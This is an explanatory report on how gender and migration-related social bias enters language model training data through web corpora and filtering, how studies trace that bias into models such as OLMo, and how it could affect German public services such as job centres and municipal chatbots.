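# Social bias in language model training data and its effects in public services: gender and migration background

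## What social bias in a language model is, and how it can reach a public service

Social bias in a large language model is a systematic difference in how the model describes or treats people because of their social group. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text a user enters. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Most of the training text comes from the web, where people write about women, men, migrants and their descendants in unequal ways, and the model learns this inequality along with grammar and facts. Researchers at first worried mainly about offensive or stereotyped wording, but the problem now also concerns public administration, because job centres, municipalities and social care departments use these models in work that affects individual citizens.

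### From web pages to an assistant

A language model learns from a body of text called a training corpus. The largest supplier of this text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives billions of web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that Common Crawl pages account for 85.3 per cent of Dolma, an openly published corpus of three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers usually add books, scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia.

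Before training, developers use software to extract plain text from the pages, delete duplicates and discard pages that fail certain rules of thumb for quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how developers build these systems, warns that automated filters can remove legitimate text in particular dialects, including African American English. A corpus therefore over-represents people who publish a lot on the web and, among them, those whose style of writing passes the filters.

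Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and the process repeats across the whole corpus. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

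Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues first trained the model on sample questions with good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some standard, such as reaching the correct result in mathematics. For the larger of their two models, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

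They also published the data, the code and the intermediate versions, which is rare. Barolo notes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the detailed composition of their corpora private. A developer that lets anyone download a model may still withhold the text it was trained on. An authority that buys such a model can examine its answers but cannot inspect its training data.

### Why good prediction requires associations with groups

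Suppose that in a corpus the words "the nurse said that" are followed by "she" 80 times in 100 and by "he" the other 20. During pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the model gives "she" the probability *q* and "he" the rest, its average penalty is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which reaches its minimum of 0.50 at *q* = 0.8. A model that treated both words as equally likely would predict this text less well, with an average penalty of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text.

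The same pressure shapes how a model stores words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts in the corpus end up with similar lists. Barolo gives the standard illustration from an early system of this kind, in which subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". This way of learning from context does not distinguish facts from stereotypes, so a model can pick up both in the same way. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, contrast two such links. Linking "prostate" more strongly to "male" than to "female" is harmless and true, while linking "doctor" more strongly to "male" is a stereotype.

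A first name can be enough to trigger a language model's gender associations. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which models read short biographies under different first names and had to state the person's occupation. The researchers gave each model more than 3.5 million such prompts. The models tended to identify occupations more accurately when the gender people associate with the name matched the occupation's stereotype, though with some inconsistencies.

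A model's output can also be more skewed than its training text, which is called amplification. In the simplest case, the software around the model always picks the most likely word, so the nurse in the example is always "she", and an 80 per cent majority in the text becomes 100 per cent in the output.

### Two kinds of harm

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines representational harm as portraying someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. Allocative harm, often called "allocational harm", occurs when resources, opportunities or services are distributed inequitably. Researchers generally trace the distinction to Barocas and colleagues in 2017. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a widely used survey, places both harms under social bias and also counts leaving a group out entirely as representational harm.

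Representational harm would occur, for example, if a municipality had a model write example stories for its website and every migrant woman in them was a cleaner. Nobody's benefits would change. Allocative harm would occur if a job centre had a model rank applicants for a limited number of training vouchers and applicants with Turkish surnames ranked lower than others with the same record, even if the model never produced a demeaning word.

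Some authors add a third kind, poorer service. If a chatbot explains parental allowance correctly in German but wrongly in Arabic, some parents will miss a deadline, even though the chatbot's answers insult no one.

The relationship between representational and allocational bias is not fully settled. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* makes a weaker claim, that representational harm is often upstream of allocational harm and also does damage in its own right. The weaker claim is safer here because a stereotype in a model's prose may or may not change a ranking, and finding out requires testing the ranking itself.

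*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) stated that organisations did not typically use language systems to allocate opportunities or resources. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had already warned that allocative harm may occur when language models are used in decisions that affect people. Language models can easily come to be used this way in public services.

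### Who has a migration background

Gender is easier to find in text than migration background. Pronouns indicate gender, and in German so do most job titles (*Lehrer* for a male teacher, *Lehrerin* for a female one). Migration background has no such marker, and even the official definition of the term needs careful reading.

Under the definition of Germany's Federal Statistical Office, a person has a migration background if they or at least one parent did not acquire German citizenship by birth (Destatis, 2022), so the category depends on citizenship despite its name. In 2021 a government expert commission recommended a different category, immigration history, which the office adopted in 2023. A person has an immigration history if they or both their parents immigrated since 1950 to what is now German territory (Destatis, *17.3% of Germany's population has immigrated since 1950*, 2023).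 The commission argued that the new category is clearer because it does not mix migration with citizenship, that it makes international comparison easier, and that the new term may carry less stigma.

In 2025 the older definition, migration background, covered 25.8 million people, or 31.1 per cent of the population, according to the bpb, the Federal Agency for Civic Education. The newer one, immigration history, covered 21.8 million, or 26.3 per cent, as The African Courier reported from the same annual survey. Grigoriev and Körner, two statisticians from the office writing for the bpb, found that nearly all of the gap in 2023 corresponded to people with only one immigrant parent. For example, a woman born in Cologne to a German mother and a father who came from Morocco as a Moroccan citizen has a migration background but no immigration history.

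Cities also define migration background differently. Munich includes all foreign citizens, as well as Germans who arrived after 1955 or have a parent who did. Münster counts descendants of migrants only until they turn eighteen (Stadt Münster, 2026).

A researcher who wants to study the group in a corpus, or in a model's answers, has to work with signals, and each one misses people:

- Citizenship. In 2023, by Grigoriev and Körner's figures, 68.5 per cent of the descendants of immigrants were German citizens, and so were a third of the immigrants themselves. Petschel, in *Der Migrationshintergrund*, an overview from the statistical office, advises against inferring migration from citizenship.
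- Birthplace. Of the 2.6 million people in Germany with a Turkish immigration history, 44 per cent were born in the country, according to Destatis' *65 Jahre Anwerbeabkommen mit der Türkei* (2026).
- Labels such as "migrant" or "refugee". Writers use them mostly when migration is the topic. A dentist of Turkish descent whom a newspaper quotes about teeth appears as a dentist.
- Names and language. A surname may come from a grandparent or a spouse, and plenty of immigrants' children speak German at home.

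Even institutes with survey data use approximate definitions of migrant background. *Migrant background*, a methods note from the federal institute for vocational training (BIBB), reports that researchers rarely match the official definition completely and that several versions are in use within the institute. So when a study reports a bias "against migrants", it matters which signal the study used, because a model's output may change a lot in response to a Syrian passport and hardly at all in response to an Arabic first name.

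### Reality, text, model, treatment

Discussions of bias often conflate three questions: whether the training text matches reality, whether the model matches the text, and whether the resulting treatment of people is fair.

Employment figures show how a population, a corpus and a model's output can differ. Destatis' *70 % der Eingewanderten sind erwerbstätig* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of immigrants aged 15 to 64 were in work in 2025, against 81 per cent of people without an immigration history. In a hypothetical corpus where only half of the immigrants whose employment status is mentioned have a job, the share is 20 points too low. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, express such a mismatch as a ratio, the frequency in the data divided by the frequency in the population. Here it is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and anything below 1 means that the data under-represent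 the group, in this case immigrants with jobs. If a model trained on this corpus wrote short biographies of a hundred immigrants and described 40 of them as employed, its share would be another ten points lower than the corpus's.

Correcting both errors would still leave the third question open. A model that reproduced the 70 per cent exactly could be unfair to an immigrant engineer at a job centre if it rated her as harder to place because of that figure, which is an average over 12.8 million people and does not reflect her own degree and work history.

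A model's gender bias can drift from both its training text and reality, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through post-training by having each version write stories about people of a given occupation and education. When the gender was left open, the model wrote about women more often than United States labour-force figures would suggest, except in heavily male occupations. Every stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character further above those of the base model. The example answers used in the first stage contained only 7.7 per cent more female than male words, too little to explain an effect of that size. A story-writing test cannot show whether anyone would get worse advice as a result.

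Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. Ahmad and colleagues call a system biased if there is a non-zero gap between groups on any widely accepted fairness measure. Waters and Honenberger define bias as a departure from some standard of symmetry, and hold that many such departures are benign. They give the example of a program that predicts prostate cancer and raises more false alarms for men than for women. Both definitions count this program as biased, but it needs attention only under the first. The first definition can help a public authority flag possible problems, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a system is at fault, since women and men, or citizens and non-citizens, sometimes need different answers.

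### Three routes from the model to the citizen

The most visible route is a chatbot that citizens use directly. No official stands in between, so citizens receive whatever the model writes. An Austrian careers chatbot, for example, advised women and men differently. This route is also the easiest to check, because any outsider can type in questions.

A language model's training data ends when its developer stops collecting text, which is a problem for authorities that run chatbots because benefit rates change every year. Barolo notes that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with no training data from after September 2024. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a chosen set of documents and the model then writes its answer from what the search found. If a resident asks a city's chatbot, "Can I get help with my rent?", the software searches the city's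 own pages, finds the current income limits and the application form, and gives both to the model with the question so that it can write a reply from them.

Retrieving facts from the city's pages makes wrong figures less likely, but its effect on social bias is harder to predict. The model still determines which of the retrieved facts appear in the answer and in what tone, and both may differ for someone who writes in broken German. Before that, the search can miss the right pages, because a differently worded question can bring up different ones. And if the city's pages portray mothers only as the parent at home, the answer can repeat that stereotype.

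On the second route, the model writes text for staff, such as draft letters, meeting notes and summaries of long files. Some social workers, for example, rely on such summaries of care records. The citizen may never see the text or learn that a model wrote it. The harm often comes from an omission or milder wording, such as "manages well" where the file had "cannot bathe without help". An official reads the result, which should be a safeguard, but Waters and Honenberger describe two ways it can fail. Staff may trust the machine more than the evidence warrants (automation bias), or tire of it and ignore it even when it is right.

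The third route is a recommendation or classification that feeds a decision. The model's output may be only a short label or a number, such as "urgent", "low prospects" or 3 out of 5, and it goes into a process that distributes money, places or attention. This route leads most directly to allocative harm. The harm is also hard to see from outside, since a citizen who receives a refusal has no other citizen's case to compare with their own.

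### The matched-pair test

In a matched-pair test, researchers create two inputs that are identical except for the person's group, give both to a system, and compare the outputs. The test is based on what Ahmad and colleagues list as counterfactual fairness, meaning that the decision would stay the same if only the protected attribute changed.

In an invented example, a tester sends a job centre's system the profile of a 34-year-old with a school-leaving certificate, six years in retail and an interest in technology, and asks whether it recommends a subsidised course in electronics. The applicant is called Lena Vogt in one version and Elif Yıldız in the other. Models usually choose words partly at random, so the same profile can get different answers, and the tester therefore runs each version 200 times. Lena gets the recommendation 120 times (60 per cent) and Elif 90 times (45 per cent).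 If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one comparison in a hundred. The profiles were otherwise identical, so the name caused the gap.

*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) used this design on a larger scale, asking five open models for job recommendations in three languages and varying only the country of origin and the pronoun.

The design gives strong evidence that the name caused a gap, but weaker evidence of what the gap means. The name Elif is a proxy, a detail from which a model can infer a group, and it may suggest a religion or a social class as well as a family history of migration. The test also does not show whether the gap came from the corpus, from post-training or from the documents that a search supplied. Some gaps are not faults. A chatbot that mentions residence permits to a Syrian citizen but not to a German one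 has given both of them correct advice. If it mentions them to Elif Yıldız, who stated no nationality and may well have been born in Cologne, it has guessed her nationality from her name.

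## What counts of web text show about women, men and migrants

Researchers can look for inequality in the training text itself by recording which words occur together, which people the text names and which pages the developers' filters discard. A decade of such measurements has produced largely consistent results for women and men. Only a few measurements cover migrants, and most of those concern ethnicity, religion or nationality.

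### Word associations

Psychologists measure unconscious stereotypes with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. If someone is slower when "women" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family", psychologists take this as a sign of a weaker mental link. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) built a version of this test for text in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, and *Science* published the work in 2017. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, computed from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the two words' contexts are, where 1 means identical contexts and 0 means unrelated ones.

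For a name such as Amy, the test takes the average cosine with eight career words ("salary", "office") and subtracts the average cosine with eight family words ("parents", "wedding"). It does this for eight female and eight male names, subtracts one group's average from the other's, and divides by the standard deviation across all sixteen names. The effect size cannot exceed 2, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. In the same vectors, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41.

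The vectors also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in United States statistics for 2015. This means the text ranks occupations almost correctly from male to female. The correlation does not show whether the text exaggerates the gaps between occupations, because it would be the same if every gap were 50% larger.

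Because the test subtracts twice, it also cannot show whether a high score arises because women's names are close to family, men's names are close to career, or both. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, therefore examined the associations for women and men separately, using vectors from more than 630 billion words of Common Crawl. They first compared 30 words for people in general, such as "someone" and "humanity", with words for women and words for men. The general words were closer to the words for men, with a medium effect size of 0.465.

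The researchers then compared words for women and men with personality traits that raters had classed as typical of women, such as "compassionate", or of men, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both sets of traits, while words for women were closer to the feminine ones. Verbs followed the same pattern. Words for people were still closer to words for men than to words for women when the researchers dropped "he" and other masculine words that English speakers use for anyone, and the same was true in a corpus of biomedical text. They left open whether this bias is stronger in languages that mark gender more heavily than English, such as German.

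Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, extend the pattern to words that do not describe people. They combined human ratings of how concrete a word is, on a scale from 1 to 5, with gender associations from twelve language models. Across roughly 100,000 English words and phrases, the more abstract ones tended to have more masculine associations in all twelve models. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, and the most masculine tenth 2.83. They found the same tendency in Mandarin, Persian, Dutch and Estonian. The average correlation was only −0.17, or about 3 per cent of the variation, so it predicts very little about any single word. But balancing every job title in a corpus would probably leave this pattern in place.

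### Counting words directly

Vectors are hard to check by hand, and word frequency distorts them. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that in GloVe vectors, the type Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used, the few thousand most common words tend to look male and rarer ones female. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), the researchers varied how often "he" occurred in a corpus. When it was rare enough, "war" and "battle" could look more female than "hostess".

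Word frequency probably does not explain the main findings. Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in how often their corpus used words for men and words for women, and Guilbeault and Desikan got similar results for single words after controlling for frequency. Frequency alone would also be unlikely to produce a 0.90 correlation with employment statistics. The gender scores of individual words are much less reliable than these overall findings.

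Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a simpler measure that anyone can recompute. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

Here p(a) is the share of sentences that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, "nurse" occurs in 1,000 and "she" in 50,000. If the two words occurred independently, about 50 sentences would contain both. Instead, 200 do, four times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. "He" occurs in 100,000 sentences, so about 100 sentences would contain both "he" and "nurse" by chance. Only 50 do, half as many, so the PMI is −1.

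Correcting for chance matters because "he" is twice as common as "she" in this corpus. The raw counts, 200 with "she" and 50 with "he", give a ratio of four to one, and the correction raises it to eight to one. However, PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs only once in the corpus, in a sentence with "she", gets a PMI of 4.3, more than twice the score of "nurse".

*First Women, Second Sex* (2015) used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the words most associated with men and with women in the opening summaries of Wikipedia biographies. The words most typical of men came from sport, above all football. Those most typical of women concerned the arts, gender itself ("first woman", "feminist") and family ("her husband", "her mother"). This partly reflects who gets a biography, since athletes are the largest group in Wikipedia's biographies and artists the second largest.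 That explanation works less well for "her husband", because many of the men with biographies were also married.

In *What Are They Filtering Out*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted people instead of words. They matched names in English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl to Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. Each of their five samples contained about 128,000 matched names, of which 78.5 per cent belonged to men and 21.5 per cent to women. The method finds only people prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it cannot separate the imbalance on the web from the imbalance in Wikidata.

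This is consistent with the equal frequencies Bailey and colleagues found, because a text can use "woman" as often as "man" and still quote, praise and criticise mostly men by name. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the developers' paper on an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, reports that "man" was over-represented but that the gender associations they examined were "not strong". Anyone who says that women are under-represented in web text should therefore say what they counted.

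### A much thinner record on migrants

Counts of how large web corpora describe migrants or refugees specifically are hard to find. Migration background has no marker as easy to count as gendered pronouns, so researchers have mostly counted words for ethnic groups, religions and nationalities, which only partly overlap with migration background.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed count in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, using C4, a filtered English version of Common Crawl with 156 billion tokens. They collected the paragraphs containing "Arab" or "Jewish" and counted the positive and negative words in them. Of these words, 73.2 per cent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent near "Arab". The gap of 7.5 points shrank to 2.0 and 1.4 when they used other lists of positive and negative words, so its direction is better established than its size. The gap was 4.5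 points in New York Times articles, but there was almost no gap in Al Jazeera articles, where most of the counted words near either term were negative.

Such associations can change with events. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared words related to Islam, such as "mosque", with words related to Christianity, such as "church", in two decades of New York Times text. The Islamic words were closer to "terror" and "bomb" throughout, and the link grew stronger after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and after 11 September 2001. The data end around 2005, a decade before large numbers of Syrian refugees reached Germany.

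Nationality words have had less attention. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) used about 2.1 million sentence pairs in which one sentence mentioned a person of a given nationality, such as a French person, and the other mentioned an evil or a good person. Nationality implies neither, so the correct answer for every pair is "neutral". For roughly a quarter of the pairs, the tested systems gave another answer a higher probability. They did worse on gender and occupation, though the word lists were too different for a strict comparison.

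*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) includes a Spanish word-association test that compares "European-Spanish" names, such as Agustina and Joaquín, with "migrant-Spanish" names, such as Yamileth and Brayan. The names may also signal social class, so even a high score would not separate bias about migration from bias about class.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also sorted their matched names by origin. Western men made up 67 per cent, Western women 17 per cent, men they call "post-colonial" 12 per cent and post-colonial women 4 per cent. The post-colonial category covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. It therefore includes people who never migrated, such as a novelist who has never left Lagos, and excludes some migrants, such as a Polish nurse in Dortmund.

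The evidence on migrants is weaker than the evidence on gender because it is scarcer, older and less directly relevant. It supports the claim that English web and news text associates some groups that include many migrants with more negative language. None of these studies measured how German text describes people with a Turkish or Syrian family history, which is what a German job centre would most need to know.

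### What the filters remove

Developers skew a corpus further when they clean it. C4's developers started with 1.4 trillion tokens of English text and kept about a ninth. One of their rules deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep a search engine from suggesting them. According to Dodge and colleagues, this rule removed 30 million of the 395 million remaining pages but 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to include a listed word. Only about 31 per cent of the deleted pages were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics or infant care.

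The word-list rule also affected some dialects far more than others. Dodge and colleagues used software that assigns text to varieties of English on the basis of tweets and census data. They found that the rule deleted 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in what they call Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07 per cent of pages in the finished corpus. The deletion rate implies that its share before the rule was only about 0.11 per cent. The rule therefore worsened the shortage, but most of it already existed, either on the web or because of earlier filtering steps.

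Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on their 2024 samples. Four of them show how much the type of filter matters:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

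The percentages show how much of the text mentioning each group the filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. This is true of the word list and the toxicity classifier, but both remove little text. The word list would lower women's share of the named people only from 21.5 to about 21.2 per cent. The quality filters in the last two rows remove far more text, and they remove more text about men. If the Reddit filter's rates apply evenly to all mentions, it would raise women's share to about 25 per cent.

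*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied who writes web text rather than whom it describes. The researchers used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who ran each site, then ran ten common filters on another page from the same site. Quality filters gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. When a filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed about a fifth of those by self-described dental assistants, wedding planners and "mamas". This is at most a hint about women's writing, because the researchers deliberately did not classify authors by gender, and one of the language filters favoured pages by people who called themselves "mummy". Nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals, although the researchers had expected them to favour the polished pages of organisations.

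The more important result for migrants is that one program that checks whether a page is in English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page connected with East Asia as one connected with Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed another English check. Lucy and colleagues found two causes. The program misclassified English text with foreign names as another language, and it gave low scores to pages that mix languages. A migrant association in Hamburg that publishes each notice in English and Turkish could have its pages removed for the second reason.

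Language models help select the text in more recent corpora. For a smaller version of FineWeb, the developers had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades, and used it to cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Developers filter this heavily because it improves test results. A model trained on the selected text scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 33 per cent for one trained on the full version.

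The selection also reduced the share of pages on business, finance and law, a category that probably includes much of the web's information on benefits and residence permits. The resulting model was worse at predicting tweets in African American English. Word associations changed as well. In the educational version, words typically associated with "man" included "king", and those associated with "woman" included "pregnancy".

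### Languages other than English

Nearly all of these counts concern English, and English corpora exclude other languages on purpose. C4 kept a page only if a program rated it at least 99 per cent likely to be in English. Coverage of English speakers also varies by country. In a sample of 175,000 C4 pages, just over half came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 per cent. Server location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, because an Indian company may rent space on an American server. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default* (2026), an audit of six open corpora that include C4 and Dolma, describes a structural bias towards American English.

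Chatbots that answer in German or Turkish have learned from text in those languages, but their developers seldom publish how much. Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, state only that a substantial portion of the training data for leading global models is English. Open multilingual corpora exist, but their makers also take shortcuts when filtering text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an adult-content filter that uses a list of about 3.7 million web addresses, maintained mainly to help schools block them. The list includes some social networks where users post their own text.

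The language gap probably affects migrants in two ways. A mostly English corpus contains little of what they write in Turkish, Arabic or Ukrainian, and little of the German debate that gives a term like *Migrationshintergrund* its meaning.

### From a count to a model

A skewed count does not prove that a model has learned the skew. Dodge and colleagues also tested a question-answering model pretrained on C4. Given a choice between two ethnic groups, it linked "Jewish" with the favourable option 67.1 per cent of the time and "Arab" 37.0 per cent. The corpus is skewed in the same direction, but the model's gap is about four times as wide, and the model had received further training on other data. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* gives another reason for caution, since a high association score in word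 vectors is a poor predictor of how a system built on them will behave. Better evidence would come from studying a corpus together with the models trained on it, which is why researchers have counted gendered words in Dolma and removed individual sources from training mixtures.

Outsiders cannot run these counts on the training data of the leading commercial models. In 2020 OpenAI still published the make-up of GPT-3's training data, which was 60 per cent filtered Common Crawl, with the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering for harmful content in those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Google's report on Gemini mentioned such filtering but explained it only by referring to the company's own policies.

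If these companies also rely heavily on Common Crawl, the skews in raw web text probably reach their models too. The effect of their filters is impossible to guess, because filtering by word list lowers women's share of the text, while quality filtering can raise it.

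## Following a bias from the training text into the model

To trace a bias from the text into the model, researchers need the corpus, the finished model and preferably its checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all three for its OLMo models, so most of the evidence comes from this one family of fairly small models trained mainly on English text.

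### Occupations in a corpus and in its model

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared the Dolma corpus with OLMo 7B, a model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of it. (LREC, a conference on language resources, published the work in 2026.) For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it and counted female words such as "she" and male words such as "husband" in the sentences that name it. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 84.8 per cent.

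Next, they had three versions of the model write about the same occupations: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and the final assistant, which was further trained on preferences. Each version received 23 prompts per occupation, some neutral and some about very good or very bad workers. They generated 50 texts per prompt at each of four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, which produced about a million texts per version and over three million in total. They counted a text as female or male only if all its gendered words were of the same gender, and discarded the others.

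Women's share of each occupation in the base model's texts closely tracked their share in the Dolma corpus, whatever the prompt or the randomness setting. But it was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the texts, so the model amplified the skew. The drop was largest in farming, fishing and forestry, at 15.7 points, while in cleaning women's share rose by 2.7 points. Exaggerated stereotypes cannot be the whole explanation, because women's share also fell by 12.6 points among healthcare practitioners.

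This result hardly changed across the four settings, one of which sampled words in proportion to the model's probabilities. The simplest cause of amplification, software that always picks the most likely word, therefore does not explain it.

Part of the 8.5 points may come from the counting method, because the researchers counted words in the corpus but counted texts that mention only one gender in the model's output. If each text contained two gendered words, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being female, both would be female in 9 per cent of texts and both male in 49 per cent. Without the mixed texts, women's share would be 9 out of 58, or 16 per cent, although 30 per cent of the words were female. Gendered words in a real text usually refer to the same person, so the true distortion is probably much smaller, but in the same direction.

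### A score without a direction

To sum up the skew in one number, Thaler and colleagues use a stereotype score, which measures how far an occupation is from an even split between female and male words. If *f* is the female share, the score is

½ ( |*f* − 0.5| + |(1 − *f*) − 0.5| ) = |*f* − 0.5|

For homemaker this gives 0.848 − 0.5 = 0.348. An even split scores 0, and an occupation with only one gender scores 0.5. The averages across all occupations were as follows:

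| Text | Average stereotype score | Women's share compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After training on example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| Final model, after training on preferences | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The final model and the corpus have the same overall stereotype score, but the score doesn't show which gender is over-represented. An occupation with 25 per cent women and one with 75 per cent women both score 0.25. The final model writes about women far more often than the corpus does and over-represents them in most occupations. In computing and mathematics, the corpus scores 0.32 because men dominate. The final model scores only 0.18 there, but its share of women is 46.6 percentage points higher than in the corpus, so women are the majority.

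The score is also best when the split is even, whatever the real workforce looks like. Healthcare support gets an almost perfect 0.01 in the corpus. Women hold most caring jobs in the United States, so an even split in healthcare support under-represents them.

Post-training raised women's share more in some sectors than in others. In the final model, it was 52 percentage points higher than in the corpus for the life and social sciences, but only 10 points higher for construction. Construction therefore remained mostly male in the model's texts, even though the model wrote about women much more often overall.

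The tuning data explain some of this. In the example answers, 39 per cent of the gendered words near occupations were female, which is more balanced than in Dolma. In the preference data, the accepted answers leaned male by 12.8 per cent on average and the rejected ones by 20.4 per cent. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training the model away from the rejected answers also moved it away from male characters. This would explain how a model can write mostly female characters in many occupations even though every set of texts it learned from leaned male. They did not test this idea by changing the preference data.

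The prompts also differed. The base model received sentence openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the two tuned versions received requests to describe a specific person in that occupation. Some of the difference between the base model and the tuned versions may therefore come from the wording. The wording does not explain the change between tuning on example answers and tuning on preferences. Both tuned versions received the same prompts, and women's share still rose by almost 17 points.

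### When a model acquires the bias

Thaler and colleagues examined a base model only after pretraining. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed models from the first step of training to the last. They evaluated more than 780 checkpoints, including checkpoints from models with 10 random starting points and from models trained on 25 different mixtures of pretraining text.

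They tested the models on two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, without having the models write any text. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rated the stereotypical sentence as more probable, after adjusting for length. In principle, 50 per cent means no overall preference.

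For OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the scores on CrowS-Pairs developed like this:

| Stage | Gender | Nationality | Race | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 38.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| After 0.5% of pretraining | 59.7% | 46.3% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| After 7% of pretraining | 63.4% | 50.9% | 58.5% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 64.7% | 53.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
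| After further training on selected text | 62.2% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Finished assistant | 65.6% | 57.9% | 56.3% | 59.7% |

Most of the increase came early in pretraining. Nearly two-thirds of the overall score's eventual rise came within the first half per cent, and almost nine-tenths by about 7 per cent. The corpus was so large that even the first half per cent contained about 21 billion tokens.

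The first row shows that a model without social bias may not score 50 per cent. Before training, the model had learned nothing about women or men, yet it picked the stereotyped sentence in 56.9 per cent of the gender pairs. The cause is probably some accidental feature of the sentences, such as their length in tokens. The change during pretraining, about 8 points for gender, is therefore a better measure of what the model learned from the text than the final score of 64.7.

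The bias score rose with general language ability. Across 40 pretraining checkpoints, it correlated at 0.90 with performance on a test of predicting the last word of a story passage. Yahia and colleagues think that both come from the model learning which words tend to occur together.

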